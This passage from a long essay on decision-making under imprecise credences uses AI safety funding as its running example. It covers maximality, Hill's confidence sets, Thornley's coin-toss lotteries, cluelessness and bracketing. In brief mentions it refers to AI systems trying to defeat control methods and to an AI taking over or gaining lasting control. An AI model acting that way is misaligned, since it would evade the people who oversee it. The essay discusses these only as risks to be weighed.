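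The commenter doubted that such structure exists, arguing that a person should drop any function that is less plausible than another, which leaves no differences in plausibility to grade. Vinding replied that people can already distinguish plausible functions from implausible ones, and it would be surprising if they could make only that one distinction. This seems right for many ordinary beliefs. For example, a weather forecaster may be unable to rule out a 20% chance of rain while finding 50% much easier to defend. It is less clear whether anyone can make similar distinctions about the effects of AI safety work.

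### If the edges are vague

DiGiovanni accepts that a representor's edges are vague, and Vinding uses this vagueness to argue against maximality. If it is unclear whether the one dissenting function belongs in the set, it is also unclear whether the donor has a preference, and any sharp answer depends on where the donor happened to set the boundary. Another proposal from the competition is to ignore a thin margin of functions at each edge. That would settle cases like the donor's, where only one function dissents, but it would help little with S, because the funder would have to ignore every function with p up to 0.5, which is the bottom quarter of the range.

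DiGiovanni and Clifton reply that vague edges also make the midpoints vague. Suppose the lowest expected value of S could reasonably be anywhere from −40 to −5, and the highest anywhere from +10 to +45. A range of −40 to +10 gives S a score of −0.6, while −5 to +45 gives it 0.8. The funder then doesn't even know which option ranks higher on the index. DiGiovanni thinks this is the usual situation when people try to compare the total consequences of their actions.

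His model of AI control shows how sensitive the index can be to extreme values. With the fixed shifts in probability considered earlier, the project's net effect ranges from −0.0203 to +0.0336, and it scores about 0.25 against doing nothing. Lowering the highest value of the benevolent future from 2 to 1, and that of Other from 1.5 to 0.5, reduces the top of the range to +0.0146 and the score to about −0.16. To rank AI control by this index, a donor would need good reasons for the most extreme values, which are usually the hardest to defend.

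Vinding concedes that some comparisons will remain unclear, but he expects far fewer than under maximality, especially if people compare a strategy that looks very good with one that looks very bad instead of with doing nothing. The index for S is positive as long as the highest expected value is further from zero than the lowest, which is a weaker requirement than ruling out harm. But a donor still has to show that a safety project's best case is further from zero than its worst case, and listing good arguments for the project doesn't establish that.

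### Grading the functions by confidence

Long before this dispute, Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* excluding probability functions that fall below a threshold of reliability. Under this proposal, an unreliable function can't block a verdict. But Gärdenfors and Sahlin give no formal rule for how the threshold should depend on the decision.

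In *Confidence and decision*, the decision theorist Brian Hill (2013) proposes that the more is at stake, the more confidence a person needs in a belief before relying on it. Hill replaces the single representor with a series of sets of probabilities, each contained in the next. The larger the set throughout which a belief holds, the more confidence the person has in it. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) compares this to a scientific community with its leading researchers at the centre, then all full professors, then every active researcher. A claim has some support if all the leading researchers accept it, and much more if every active researcher does.

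A second component, the cautiousness coefficient, assigns each decision to one of the sets according to its stakes. The person can then apply any rule for imprecise credences to that set. Suppose the funder has three sets for S, with these invented numbers:

| Stakes | Values of p | Expected value of S | Maximality: S or doing nothing | Γ-maximin: S or K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.53 to 0.57 | 6 to 14 | S | S |
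| Medium | 0.51 to 0.60 | 2 to 20 | S | K |
| High | 0.45 to 0.65 | −10 to +30 | No preference | K |

The functions with p below 0.5 can block a preference for S only when the stakes are high. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, develops the version based on unanimity, in which preferences are indeterminate exactly when the person has less confidence than the stakes require. This version also keeps independence. If the stakes stay the same, adding a background shared by both options doesn't change how any of the functions compares them.

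Hill gives a plausible example of relying on different beliefs at different stakes. An urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and at least 20 white. Someone might pay no more than $100,000 for a ticket that pays $1 million if the next ball is black, but much more than 10 cents for one that pays $1. Hill shows that this apparent inconsistency doesn't expose a person to a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

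The approach also separates a donor's view of the evidence from their caution. Two donors might have the same sets for S and still choose differently, because one is willing to rely on weaker beliefs when a lot is at stake. With a single representor, nobody can tell whether a donor's wide range reflects thin evidence or a cautious temperament. Hill would have experts supply the sets and policymakers decide how cautious to be.

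Hill's rule does less to support AI safety work than it first appears to. On the Greaves and MacAskill estimates, even a $100 grant could affect a trillion expected lives, so an impartial altruist who measures stakes by possible consequences would have to use the largest set of probability functions. If the project does harm on some of those functions, the unanimity version gives the same result as ordinary maximality. The donor could use a smaller set by measuring stakes by the size of the grant instead. But then they might approve a million grants of $1,000 one at a time while having no preference for funding the same $1 billion programme as a whole.

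Either way, the donor needs a reason to be more confident in some functions than in others. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill 2025) takes climate science as a model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 3°C. The panel has high confidence that the warming is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

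A similar assessment of AI control would have to grade the claims that the research lowers the risk of a takeover and that the futures it makes more likely are better. Researchers could start with the first claim, for instance by testing whether control methods still work when an AI system tries to defeat them. The Gärdenfors and Sahlin method needs the same grading and a threshold chosen before anyone sees which projects it favours.

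## Do additional options and lotteries rule anything out?

Grading the functions requires a view about which ones the evidence supports best. Elliott Thornley tries to avoid relying on such a view in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, posted on the EA Forum in August 2026. Thornley keeps the unanimity requirement but adds lotteries over the existing options. The essay won the $2,500 first prize in the cluelessness competition (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026).

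It uses two definitions:

- An action is nowhere-optimal if, under every function in the representor, some other available action has a higher expected value.
- An action is somewhere-uniquely-optimal if, under at least one function, it has a higher expected value than every other available action.

On the earlier menu of S, its opposite O, and H (returning the money for a fee, worth −1), H is nowhere-optimal, yet maximality permits it. But if the funder tosses a fair coin to decide between the two projects, the expected value is

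½(200p − 100) + ½(100 − 200p) = 0

The terms in p cancel, so the toss beats H by 1 under every probability function. Maximality therefore excludes H when the toss is an option, even though the funder has learned nothing about p.

Thornley's example uses a proposition X, whose probability could be anything from below 0.01 to above 0.99. One option saves 100 lives if X is true, another saves 100 if X is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives in expectation, whatever the probability of X. So the sure option would have to save at least 50 lives to be best under even one probability function. Thornley cites a 1961 remark by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa about an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on has exactly a one-half chance of winning.

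### Why some lottery always wins

The coin toss is an instance of a general result. If an action is nowhere-optimal, some lottery over the available actions has a higher expected value than that action under every function.

One way to see why is to imagine a game in which one player picks a lottery and the opponent picks a function from the representor. The player's score is the amount by which the lottery beats H under that function. If the opponent moves first, the player can always win, because H is nowhere-optimal, so some action beats it under any function the opponent picks. John von Neumann proved that in games of this kind the player can guarantee the same score when moving first. So one lottery must beat H under every function in the representor. For S, O and H, the guaranteed score is 1 whether the player moves first or second.

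*Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026) traces the result to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s and to a 1984 paper by the game theorist David Pearce, who rediscovered it. Battigalli proves it for a player who may hold any belief about what the other players will do. A representor allows only some beliefs, so Thornley also requires that the menu be finite (or meet a technical condition that replaces finiteness) and that the representor include its boundary and every average of its members.

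Thornley's result depends on the condition about averages. Suppose the representor contained only p = 0.45 and p = 0.65, and the menu was S, O and K, which has a sure benefit of 5. K would be nowhere-optimal, since O is worth 10 at 0.45 and S is worth 30 at 0.65. But no lottery would beat K under both functions. An even toss between S and O is worth 0 under each, and shifting the odds towards either project makes the lottery worth less than 0 under one of them. If the representor also includes the values in between, K is no longer nowhere-optimal, because it is the best option when p is near 0.5. Averaging can produce beliefs that nobody holds, but someone who leaves out the in-between values for that reason can't rely on Thornley's result.

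Troffaes noted that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options once people can randomise. In his menu of six gambles, a lottery with a 20% chance of gamble 2 and an 80% chance of gamble 3 has an expected value of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If that lottery is available, maximality, Γ-maximin and minimax regret all rule out the option that pays a certain 2.35.

### From lotteries to preferences

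DiGiovanni's normative premise ties an impartial altruist's preferences to what they expect their idealised self would conclude. Thornley doesn't try to define "expect" fully, and relies on three principles instead:

1. Dissent: if some function in your representor gives B a higher expected value than A, you can't expect your idealised self to rank A above B.
2. Unanimity: if every function gives A a higher expected value than B, you can expect this.
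3. Justification: if you can expect your idealised self to rank A above B, you are justified in preferring A.

Thornley thinks DiGiovanni should accept all three. Ideal reflection could end at any function in the representor, which supports Dissent, and when all the functions agree, no part of the person's belief state supports the opposite conclusion. Unanimity and Justification then imply that the funder is justified in preferring the coin toss to H. This contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion that impartial altruism justifies no preference between any two actions. DiGiovanni could answer that lotteries are actions too, so his empirical premise already implies that the toss and H are incomparable. His argument would then be valid again, but the premise would be false whenever an available action is nowhere-optimal.

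Thornley also has a less convincing argument that doesn't need a coin. If only consequences matter, choosing the option that saves one life seems wrong, and only a preference for one of the bets could make it wrong. Yet Dissent and DiGiovanni's first premise together rule out that preference. But E-admissibility excludes H because of the whole menu, without ranking either project above it, so the funder can agree that H is a mistake and still have no preference between H and S.

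### Choosing an action that is best somewhere

Thornley proposes that it is wrong to choose a nowhere-optimal action and permissible to choose a somewhere-uniquely-optimal one. The second claim follows from Dissent. If S alone is best under some function, any lottery that could select another action is also worse than S under that function, because its expected value is an average that includes something worse than S. So nobody can be justified in preferring anything to S.

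The rule never recommends the coin toss itself, since an average can't exceed all of the values being averaged. It also doesn't cover actions that tie for best without ever being the single best. The table shows what happens to different third options when S and O are also available.

| Third option | Sure value | Where it is best | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | +5 | Alone, when p is between 0.475 and 0.525 | Permitted |
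| Doing nothing | 0 | Tied with S and O at p = 0.5 | None |
| H | −1 | Nowhere | Excluded |

Thornley suggests finding a permitted action by starting with the probabilities you would state if someone forced you to give numbers. Those probabilities presumably belong to your representor, so the action that maximises expected value under them is best under at least one function in it. If several actions tie, a tiny change to one probability, say from 80% to 79.999%, can break the tie. Thornley concludes that the principles lead "almost back to where we began", with people picking a probability function and maximising expected value.

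A commenter objected that the reasoning behind the choice is quite different. Someone with a precise credence uses the same function every time and thinks the chosen action is best, while someone following Thornley's rule only avoids impermissible actions and may use different functions at different times. Thornley agreed that "almost" might have been an overstatement. Someone who applies the rule separately to each of Elga's two bets, using a different function each time, may refuse both and miss out on the sure $5.

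The rule excludes H because the coin toss beats it under every function, but this leaves the funder with S or O, each of which is worse than H under some functions. At p = 0.45, S is worse than H by 9, and at p = 0.65, O is worse by 29. A funder who gives up H for one of the projects is therefore not guaranteed to do better.

### The $5 donation

H is invented, so Thornley needs a real action that is nowhere-optimal. The essay proposes a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish. For this to be best under some function in the donor's representor, the donor would have to be able to single it out by reflecting carefully on the evidence they already have. But the donor could also give $4.99 or $5.01. To rank $5.00 above both, they would need to believe in something like a threshold, so that $4.99 achieves too little and the last cent of $5.01 is wasted. Thornley thinks reflection alone could hardly produce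 such a belief.

This suggested a general test, in which an action counts as nowhere-optimal if reflection couldn't lead you to rank it above all the slight variants on either side of it.

Buhler and Clifton worried that the test excludes too much, since the same reasoning applies to any amount given to any organisation. Thornley answered that extreme actions can pass. Someone who gives away all their money can't give more, and may have reason to think giving less would be worse. But if donations made a millisecond apart count as different actions, even giving everything might fail the test. Thornley accepted this and called such failures a forgivable result of human limits.

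Another reader found a logical error. A nowhere-optimal action must be strictly worse than something else under every function. The test shows only that $5.00 is never strictly better than both of its neighbours, so the three amounts might sometimes tie. Thornley conceded the point. He had assumed that if an action is never the single best and is sometimes worse than another, some lottery must be at least as good under every function and better under at least one. Doing nothing is a counterexample when the other options are S and O. It is never the single best, and it is worse than one of the projects whenever p differs from 0.5. But no lottery meets the condition, because the even toss is also worth exactly 0 and any uneven toss is worth less than 0 on one side of p = 0.5.

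Ties like this are easy to produce. Suppose every dollar given to a charity has the same expected effect, g. If g is positive, giving $5.01 is better than giving $5.00, and if g is negative, giving $4.99 is better. A donor who can't tell whether the charity does good or harm has some probability functions on which g is positive and others on which it is negative. Some weighted average of these functions makes g zero, and under that average, donations of every size are equally good.

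Thornley has replaced the variants test and now asks whether reflection could lead you to judge that the action has the highest or joint-highest expected value of all your options. He thinks the $5 donation still fails, but admits that this test is much harder to apply. His verdict is plausible, because a donor has thousands of other uses for $5, and it would be surprising if none of them did any good under a function on which Make-A-Wish has no net effect. But reaching that verdict requires judging all the donor's options, which the comparison with $4.99 and $5.01 was supposed to make unnecessary.

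Even if the donation is nowhere-optimal, the lottery that beats it could be spread over a huge number of actions, and the donor may have no way of finding it. One commenter argued that a better option rules out a worse one only if the person can choose the better one. Thornley replied that choosing B still seems wrong if you remember working out that some third option was better than B under every function but have forgotten which option it was. The commenter shared this intuition but doubted whether an option you can't identify counts as available to you.

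### Preferring a lottery to both of its prizes

Clifton's most theoretical objection is to the coin toss. Before the toss, the funder prefers it to H. Heads gives the funder S and tails gives O, but both are incomparable with H, so the funder knows in advance that the preference will disappear however the coin lands. Clifton calls this a kind of dynamic inconsistency, and tends to think that nobody should have to prefer a lottery to an option if they don't prefer either of the lottery's prizes to that option.

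Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, supports the same idea with the example of a shopper. The shopper has no preference between keeping their fruit and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping it and trading two apples for four oranges. An even lottery over the two trades gives them one extra apple and one extra orange on average, which they would like. But the shopper will end up with only one of the trades, and they prefer neither to keeping their fruit.

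Negative Dominance, which Tarsney and colleagues used against incomparability, forbids a preference for this lottery. Strictly speaking, it doesn't forbid a preference for the funder's toss, because one final outcome of S, +100, is clearly better than H. Clifton applies the idea one step earlier, to the projects the coin selects. His objection is still stronger than the one from the two boxes of holidays. Someone could prefer the larger box because one of its prizes, A with $20, is better than A alone, and still agree with Clifton about S, O and H.

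Another comment in the discussion pointed out that the preference for lotteries can look stranger than it does with a single coin toss. Suppose the funder could also return the money for a slightly higher fee, an option worth −1.1. A lottery with an 80% chance of the higher fee, a 10% chance of S and a 10% chance of O is worth −0.88, so it beats H under every function. Yet the funder has an 80% chance of ending up with something definitely worse than H, and otherwise gets S or O, neither of which they prefer to H.

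Avoiding these preferences means giving up other principles. Lederman proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with the standard Independence axiom. Under this axiom, a preference between two lotteries should stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. Clifton had criticised Vinding's index for violating a similar principle. Thornley adds that anyone who rejects the preference for the toss has to give up Dissent, Unanimity or Justification.

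As a repair, Clifton suggested enlarging the representor until a person's present attitudes match the ones they expect to have after the toss. In the funder's case, this means adding functions that link the coin to the projects. Under one of them, S lowers the risk with probability 0.45 if the coin lands heads and 0.65 if it lands tails. The toss would then select S when S is worth −10 and O when O is worth −30, for an average of −20, so it would no longer beat H under every function. But nobody believes that a fair coin affects a safety project, and Thornley objected that no reflection on the evidence would lead to such a function. Clifton replied that the added functions could represent how a person chooses instead of what they believe, though he also worried that the repair might create too much imprecision.

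For someone who already accepts maximality, it seems better to keep the preference for the toss. All the rules in this debate start from the requirement to prefer an option that is better under every function, and giving up the preference would violate it. DiGiovanni's policy against money pumps can also handle the inconsistency, since it would stop the funder from switching to H after the toss, but it has the same drawback of letting a past option affect a present choice.

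### Staying at an AI company or campaigning for a pause

Clifton's other two objections matter more for decisions about AI. First, people may be unable to tell the two kinds of action apart in practice, because real strategies differ in so many details that an argument like the one about $5 might cast doubt on any of them. Second, being the single best action under one function is very weak support. In Clifton's example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best for an employee under one function and terrible under another, which favors leaving to push for a pause in AI development. He is reluctant to let such weak support override other plausible moral views.

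Suppose common-sense morality strongly favours a nowhere-optimal action and gives only weak support to two somewhere-uniquely-optimal ones, each of which looks disastrous under the probability function that makes the other optimal. Clifton thinks the first action should at least be permissible. Thornley can allow this, because his rule covers only reasons based on impartial consequences. He compares choosing that action to refusing to push someone in front of a trolley to save five people, which may be wrong by that standard but permissible overall. This reply avoids some bad recommendations, but it means that the rule doesn't settle what to do.

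Suppose that staying is worth the same as S and campaigning the same as O. The rule permits both, although the wrong choice could be worth 60 less than the other at p = 0.65. The rule is more informative about compromises. If the employee tried to do both part-time and lost the trust of both sides, the result might be worth 5 less than the average of the two careers under every function. Tossing a coin between the careers would then be better, so the rule excludes the compromise. If inside knowledge made the campaign more effective, and the compromise was worth 5 more than the average, it would be worth the same as K, and the rule would permit it. The employee can judge whether a compromise is better or worse than the average without any view about p.

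Doing nothing is harder to rule out. If the value of campaigning were 2 lower, campaigning would do good only when p was below 0.49, while staying would do good only when p was above 0.5. Between those values, doing nothing would be the single best option, so the rule would permit it. A donor who wants to rule it out has to show that, under each function, at least one available strategy does good.

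Donors may sometimes be able to show this. Let Q be a second safety project worth 120 − 200p, which is +30 at p = 0.45 and −10 at p = 0.65. Neither S nor Q alone is better than doing nothing under every function, but splitting the money equally between them is worth 10 whatever the value of p, provided the effects scale with the money. Michael St. Jules, whom Thornley cites, makes a similar point about portfolios of projects. Splitting the money also avoids Clifton's inconsistency, since there is no coin toss after which the preference could disappear. But it works only if one project does well where the other does badly, and donors would need evidence for that. Someone choosing between two full-time jobs usually can't split their time, and would have to toss the coin and keep to the result.

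## Does the lack of a ranking mean paralysis?

Someone who can't rank two careers, and can't split their time between them, still has to do something with their working life. Critics often say that imprecise credences leave such a person paralysed. This could mean any of three claims:

- People ought to do nothing.
- People may do anything.
- The total consequences of people's actions, counted impartially, give no overall reason to choose one action over another.

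DiGiovanni defends only the last claim, and he thinks other values rule out many of the actions that impartial altruism can't exclude.

### What maximality permits

If every pair of options is incomparable, maximality excludes nothing. Suppose Jane, from MacAskill's example, took the job on DeepMind's safety team and now wonders whether to leave. If staying, moving to a university and giving up AI to run a bakery are all incomparable, maximality permits her to do any of them.

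She may also do nothing, but doing nothing has no special status. If staying is worth between −10 and +30 compared with resigning, then resigning is worth between −30 and +10 compared with staying. Not knowing whether her work does harm is no reason to stop, because stopping might do harm too. If she resigned, somebody else would fill her post, and she would spend her time and money differently. Maximality sometimes rules out doing nothing, as it did when the funder could choose K, which had a sure benefit of 5.

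Maximality can permit so much that it poses a problem for the theory. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, kicking a puppy might upset a bystander who works on AI safety and make them work harder, which might lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it. If only total consequences mattered, maximality would permit the kick. Some critics conclude that the argument for cluelessness must be wrong somewhere. DiGiovanni answers that we have reasons against cruelty that don't depend on its effects on the far future. This answers the puppy case well but helps less when numbers matter. On any plausible morality, a rescuer should save two drowning children instead of one, and that is a judgment about consequences.

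In September 2026 DiGiovanni clarified that he doesn't deny that impartial reasons exist. Saving a child's life, for example, is a reason to donate bednets. He claims only that the balance of reasons favours neither donating nor keeping the money. As Vinding objected, this claim doesn't follow from maximality alone.

### Better than nothing, but not better than the alternative

Donors who worry about backfiring often look for projects that are better than doing nothing under every function. DiGiovanni points out that such a project may still be no better than one that fails this test. K is better than doing nothing under every function and S isn't, yet the funder has no preference between them. A safety researcher who finds a harmless project therefore has a reason to choose it over doing nothing, but may have no reason to choose it over a riskier project.

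Other people's plans can make even a harmless project doubtful. Suppose that K might hire away the staff of another funder who would otherwise have carried out S, and that this happens with probability q. K is then worth

5 − q(200p − 100)

At p = 0.65 this is 5 − 30q, which is negative if q is more than 1/6. K is then no longer better than doing nothing under every function, even though S, the project it might prevent, wasn't clearly good either. This could easily happen in a small field, where new groups have to recruit from existing ones.

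### Can other reasons decide?

DiGiovanni suggests that people can act on values that don't depend on impartial altruism, such as integrity, compassion and care for those they love. Some of these values would help Jane more than others in deciding whether to stay in AI safety.

Honesty rules out only a few of Jane's options. She may not exaggerate or hide a test result, wherever she works. She also shouldn't tell donors that her research does the most good in expectation if she thinks nobody can make that comparison. DiGiovanni would prefer people in her position to admit that they have no idea whether an idealised version of themselves would favour their work, and that they do it because nobody has offered anything better. He thinks this would make them more open to better options.

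Duties to people now alive give more guidance. An AI takeover that killed everyone would be terrible for them, whatever the AI went on to do. Someone acting on these duties can therefore avoid comparing a rogue AI's future with a human one, which is the hardest comparison in DiGiovanni's model of AI control. They still have to ask whether safety work lowers the risk and whether other work would help living people more.

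On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of safety spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, this saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, or about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. But these figures assume only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 1%, the bottom of the usual expert range, the cost falls to $1,250 per life. Someone who gives priority to living people could therefore reasonably stay in AI safety if they have good reason to think the work lowers the risk in their lifetime.

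Compassion may lead people to causes other than AI safety. In the discussion around *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, an August 2026 comment on DiGiovanni's essays, one reader said they would have been much more likely to work on AI safety if they hadn't read the essays. The reader works on animal welfare, which they already cared about. This is only one person's account, but it suggests people who stop relying on impartial comparisons may return to causes they already cared about.

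It is also unclear how to combine these values with impartial altruism. Suppose Jane has promised her colleagues that she will stay another year. The impartial value of staying ranges from −10 to +30, and she values keeping the promise at 50 on the same scale. If she gives impartial altruism 90% of the weight and the promise 10%, staying scores between −4 and +32, so she is still undecided. The promise settles her choice only if impartial altruism gets less than five sixths of the weight. If the impartial value ranged from minus a million to plus a million, impartial altruism would have to get almost no weight for the promise to settle it. Jane could instead leave impartial altruism out whenever it doesn't rank her options, which is a form of bracketing.

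Another approach is to rank the values. In lexical filtering, which Kuutti Lappalainen proposed in the EA Forum's 2026 competition, a person applies their most important value first and uses the next one only to choose among the options that remain. If impartial welfare comes first and loyalty second, no amount of loyalty can outweigh a clear gain in welfare. But if welfare can't rule out any option, the person makes every decision based on loyalty, even if they think it is infinitely less important.

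Lexical filtering can also make a choice depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the funder's second value is respecting its donors' wishes. The donors would most like the funder to keep the money in reserve, would accept S, and like K least.

| Available options | Left after applying impartial welfare | Chosen after applying the donors' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| S, K, doing nothing | S, K | S |
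| S, doing nothing | S, doing nothing | Doing nothing |
| S, K | S, K | S |
| K, doing nothing | K | K |

With all three options available, the funder supports S. If K is withdrawn, the funder does nothing, even though they were never going to choose K. Similarly, whether Jane keeps her job could depend on whether a job she doesn't want is still open. Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, two-step models and justified choice*, shows that methods which use a secondary criterion in this way risk such inconsistencies, and suggests restricting which secondary criteria can be used.

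The last three rows also form a circle, because the funder chooses S over K, nothing over S, and K over nothing. This exposes the funder to a money pump, a series of trades that it would accept one by one but that together leave it worse off. The funder can avoid the loss by planning the whole sequence in advance, so the circle isn't a decisive objection to using other values. But it does mean that other values can't always be added afterwards as simple tie-breakers.

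### Why not ignore the argument?

A common pragmatic reply is that people can ignore an argument that doesn't guide action. If the argument is right, no choice is better than any other, so they lose nothing by acting as if it were wrong.

The forum user tobycrisford defended a version of this reply in the same competition, using a box of 100 balls, each either red or blue. A gambler has seen 99 of them, all red, and has to bet on the last. If the gambler started out thinking simple patterns are more likely, they should now be over 99% confident that the last ball is red. If they started out thinking every colouring equally likely, they should still be only 50% confident. On the second view, both colours are equally good bets at even odds, so the gambler loses nothing by assuming that simple patterns are more likely and betting on red.

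DiGiovanni's answer is that a wager like this works only if the possibility being ignored makes the options equally good. Cluelessness makes them incomparable instead. Suppose a funder gives weight w to the view that S is worth 10, and the remaining weight to a view on which both options are equally good. The total is 10w, so even a tiny w is enough to favour S. If the remaining weight goes to the range from −10 to +30 instead, the lowest total is

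10w − 10(1 − w) = 20w − 10

S is then better than doing nothing under every function only if w is more than one half. Although the range gives no guidance, the funder can't ignore it, because it includes the possibility that S does harm.

It is also unclear what ignoring the argument would mean in practice. Someone who trusts best guesses about total consequences should consider many strange possibilities, while someone who counts only the effects they understand might donate to bednet charities.

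tobycrisford suggests starting from the assumption that the difference between any two actions is usually small, about the size of one person's welfare. Suppose a donor's starting distribution for the good a donation does is normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one life. A solid estimate of one life saved, with a standard error of half a life, raises the donor's expectation to 0.8 lives. A fragile estimate of a million lives, with a standard error of ten million, raises it to only a hundred-millionth of a life. The donor would choose bednets over AI safety.

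tobycrisford justifies this starting point mainly by saying that it makes good decisions possible. But any precise starting point lets a donor choose, including one on which huge effects are common and AI safety comes out ahead. The usefulness of having an answer therefore doesn't show which answer to adopt.

### Research, saving and capacity-building

Many people who find direct work hard to judge would rather prepare for later. DiGiovanni divides ways of preparing into high-footprint and low-footprint strategies. High-footprint strategies, such as building a movement or seeking influence over AI companies, can go wrong in much the same ways as direct safety work. Low-footprint strategies include saving money, contacting a few people who share the same priorities, and doing research and sharing it selectively.

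Vinding argues for two low-footprint strategies: improving estimates of which projects are best, and building up money and skilled people for later use. The two support each other, since better estimates guide spending and more resources fund better estimates. He also thinks the history of plans that backfired gives this approach some support. New discoveries have often reversed the case for particular large interventions, but they have less often shown that learning more or keeping resources flexible was a mistake. If more discoveries are coming, people who can change course will benefit most from them.

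He concedes that people's values may change before they use what they have saved. But long-term studies find that the relative importance adults give to values such as benevolence stays fairly stable, so people will probably still care about roughly the same things later.

DiGiovanni replies that even quiet preparation has side effects that are hard to weigh. A donor who saves might inspire others to save money they would otherwise have given to something urgent and valuable. Someone who studies which interventions are robust might become interested in a worse one. Either change could affect who controls advanced AI, and so matter far more than the intended benefit.

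Maximality raises another problem. Suppose the funder would later choose S by default, but K after more thought. Since the funder doesn't prefer K to S, they have no reason to prefer thinking more.

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* says it would be strange if trying to become less clueless were no better than acting at random. Learning helps people pursue most other goals, and the comment sees no reason why it would be dangerous for impartial altruism. It acknowledges dilation and the cost of research. These are reasons to choose research carefully, but they don't show that research in general is no better than doing nothing.

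Side effects matter more when they are large compared with the benefit of learning. The conclusive study of S described earlier had a net value between 35 and 55, so it would still beat doing nothing as long as its side effects couldn't do more than 35 worth of harm. An evening of reading seems unlikely to do that much. But the benefit of research or savings comes mostly from what people later do with them, and those later actions may have large side effects. For example, a donor who saves for ten years and then funds an AI company still runs the risks of funding one.

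Vinding answers that large and uncertain side effects weaken the case for a strategy but don't remove it. This follows if preferences can come in degrees, though DiGiovanni thinks the degrees would be too vague to help. Vinding's argument is strongest for research that changes little besides the researcher's own knowledge, and weaker for recruiting people, because recruits will have their own plans.

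Research also has to be able to reduce cluelessness. In *AMA*, a July 2026 question session, DiGiovanni accepted that enough information and good enough theory could do so in principle, but he considered the bar very high. Even if AI made forecasts of the next several years much more accurate, he doubts the improvement would carry over to the far future. More advanced AI might succeed, unless the answer depends on facts nobody can learn, such as what happens in parts of reality that can't affect ours.

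A questioner in the same session thought that effective altruists now mostly refine considerations they already knew about in 2016 and find fewer new ones. If so, people may be unaware of less than DiGiovanni suggests, but they may also learn less by waiting for new considerations to emerge. DiGiovanni answered that refinement can matter too, since people may know vaguely about a danger and underestimate it until they see how it would happen. This supports research into how particular AI safety projects could backfire, because the broad dangers are already familiar.

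### Is there time to wait?

Saving and research help only if there will still be something useful to do later. Suppose the funder can wait a year for a free study of S, then support S only if the study indicates that it works. Let x be the probability that AI development will have made S impossible by then.

If the study is always right, waiting is worth 100p(1 − x). Supporting S now is worth 200p − 100. With p between 0.45 and 0.65, waiting is better under every function as long as x is below about 54%. If the study is right only 60% of the time, waiting is worth

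(100p − 40)(1 − x)

Even if x is zero, waiting is worth only 5 to 25. It is then 15 better than S at p = 0.45 and 5 worse at p = 0.65, so the two are incomparable. Waiting beats acting now under every function only if the study is right more than 65% of the time, and the study must be even more accurate if the opportunity might disappear.

One reader of Vinding's essay pointed out that new technology can make the same work much cheaper for those who wait, as AI has done for some software projects, but that opportunities can also disappear in the meantime. More capable AI could have both effects, by helping researchers study the far future and by giving a company, a government or the AI itself lasting control before the researchers finish. A donor who plans to let better AI settle the question is relying on that AI being trustworthy, which is what safety research is supposed to ensure.

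The donor could support a pause in AI development to gain time. But a pause is itself a direct intervention with disputed effects, and the donor would have to judge it before having the extra time to study it.

Vinding allows that the most urgent opportunity may be a form of capacity-building. For example, if timelines are short, training researchers now could be more useful than saving money to train them after the important decisions have been made. But training has more side effects than saving. Some of the new researchers may join companies that use their skills to build more powerful systems, so the donor needs evidence about where they are likely to work.

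## Can one set aside the effects one cannot weigh?

Jane could settle her decision by leaving impartial altruism out of it. Less drastically, she could keep it and leave out only the effects she can't weigh. Donors to bednet charities often reason this way. They know that a net may save a child but have no idea how it will affect the next thousand years, so they decide on the basis of the child. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into two exact rules for people with imprecise credences.

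Both rules start from a list of beneficiaries, and an option's total value is the sum of its value for each of them. For any beneficiary or group, the comparison between two options is indeterminate if one option is better for them under some functions in the representor and worse under others. Otherwise it is determinate.

- Bottom-up bracketing: drop each beneficiary for whom the comparison is indeterminate, add up the value for the rest, and choose the option that is better for them.
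- Top-down bracketing: find the largest groups for which the comparison is determinate, meaning groups that nobody else could join without making it indeterminate. Choose A over B if A is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one.

Kollin and colleagues illustrate the rules with Mogensen's two charities. In a slightly altered version of their example, bednets from the Against Malaria Foundation give one child a benefit of 10, and Make-A-Wish gives another child a benefit of 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after a donation to Make-A-Wish. After a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, because nobody knows how saving children affects population size.

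| Beneficiary | Advantage of bednets over Make-A-Wish |
|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | +10 |
| Child who would get a wish | −1 |
| Future generations | −75 to +30 |
| Everyone together | −66 to +39 |

Maximality gives no preference, because the total could favour either charity. Bottom-up bracketing drops future generations and keeps the two children, for whom bednets are better by 9. Top-down bracketing gives the same answer, since the two children form the only largest group. (The paper uses 0.3 instead of 0.1 as the lowest probability. Bednets are then never better for future generations, so that comparison is determinate too, and neither rule would choose bednets.)

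Kollin and colleagues allow the ranking to be about which option to choose, even if neither is better, and they don't claim that bednets do more good in total. This distinction matters because the philosopher Brian Hedden argues, about a related principle, that if the reasons concerning one person don't balance exactly, there is no tie for a further reason to break. Likewise, in mild sweetening, a bonus of 5 did not make S better than doing nothing. But if that bonus went to someone whom S didn't otherwise affect, then under both forms of bracketing the funder should support S.

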